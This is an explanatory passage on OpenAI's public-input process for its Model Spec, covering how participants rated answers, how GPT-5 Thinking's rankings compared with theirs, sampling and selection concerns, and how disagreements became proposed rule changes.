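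For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI showed participants specific answers instead of asking them for general rules. The same participants later contributed to *CoVal*. OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements were most common over political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. The 80% figure may overstate support for the Model Spec itself, because OpenAI had trained the ranking model partly on human preferences.

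A thousand participants may be enough. In a random sample of that size, a percentage has a margin of error of about 3 points, even for a population of 900 million. Selection is a bigger concern. OpenAI's participants had to read English, about a third lived in the US, and OpenAI chose the prompts.

The question organizers ask also affects how people judge. Someone rating an answer about their own quarrel with a brother or sister has an interest in winning it, but if asked what a chatbot should tell everybody, they may also consider the sibling's side. Anthropic invited participants to make this kind of general judgment. OpenAI's participants judged individual answers, and the company acknowledges that they didn't necessarily consider wider effects on society, such as large-scale political persuasion.

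OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. A reasoning model looked for changes to the Model Spec that would bring its rankings closer to those of the participants, and a researcher read the responses and drafted changes. The researcher recognized that participants wanted the chatbot to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed, but the manual method would be harder to use with many more people.

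OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, accepting some, postponing others and rejecting the rest. It says it is less likely to accept changes to the rules with the most authority, so the public has the least influence over the limits that users can't override. OpenAI didn't ask the participants whether its final proposals reflected what they had meant.
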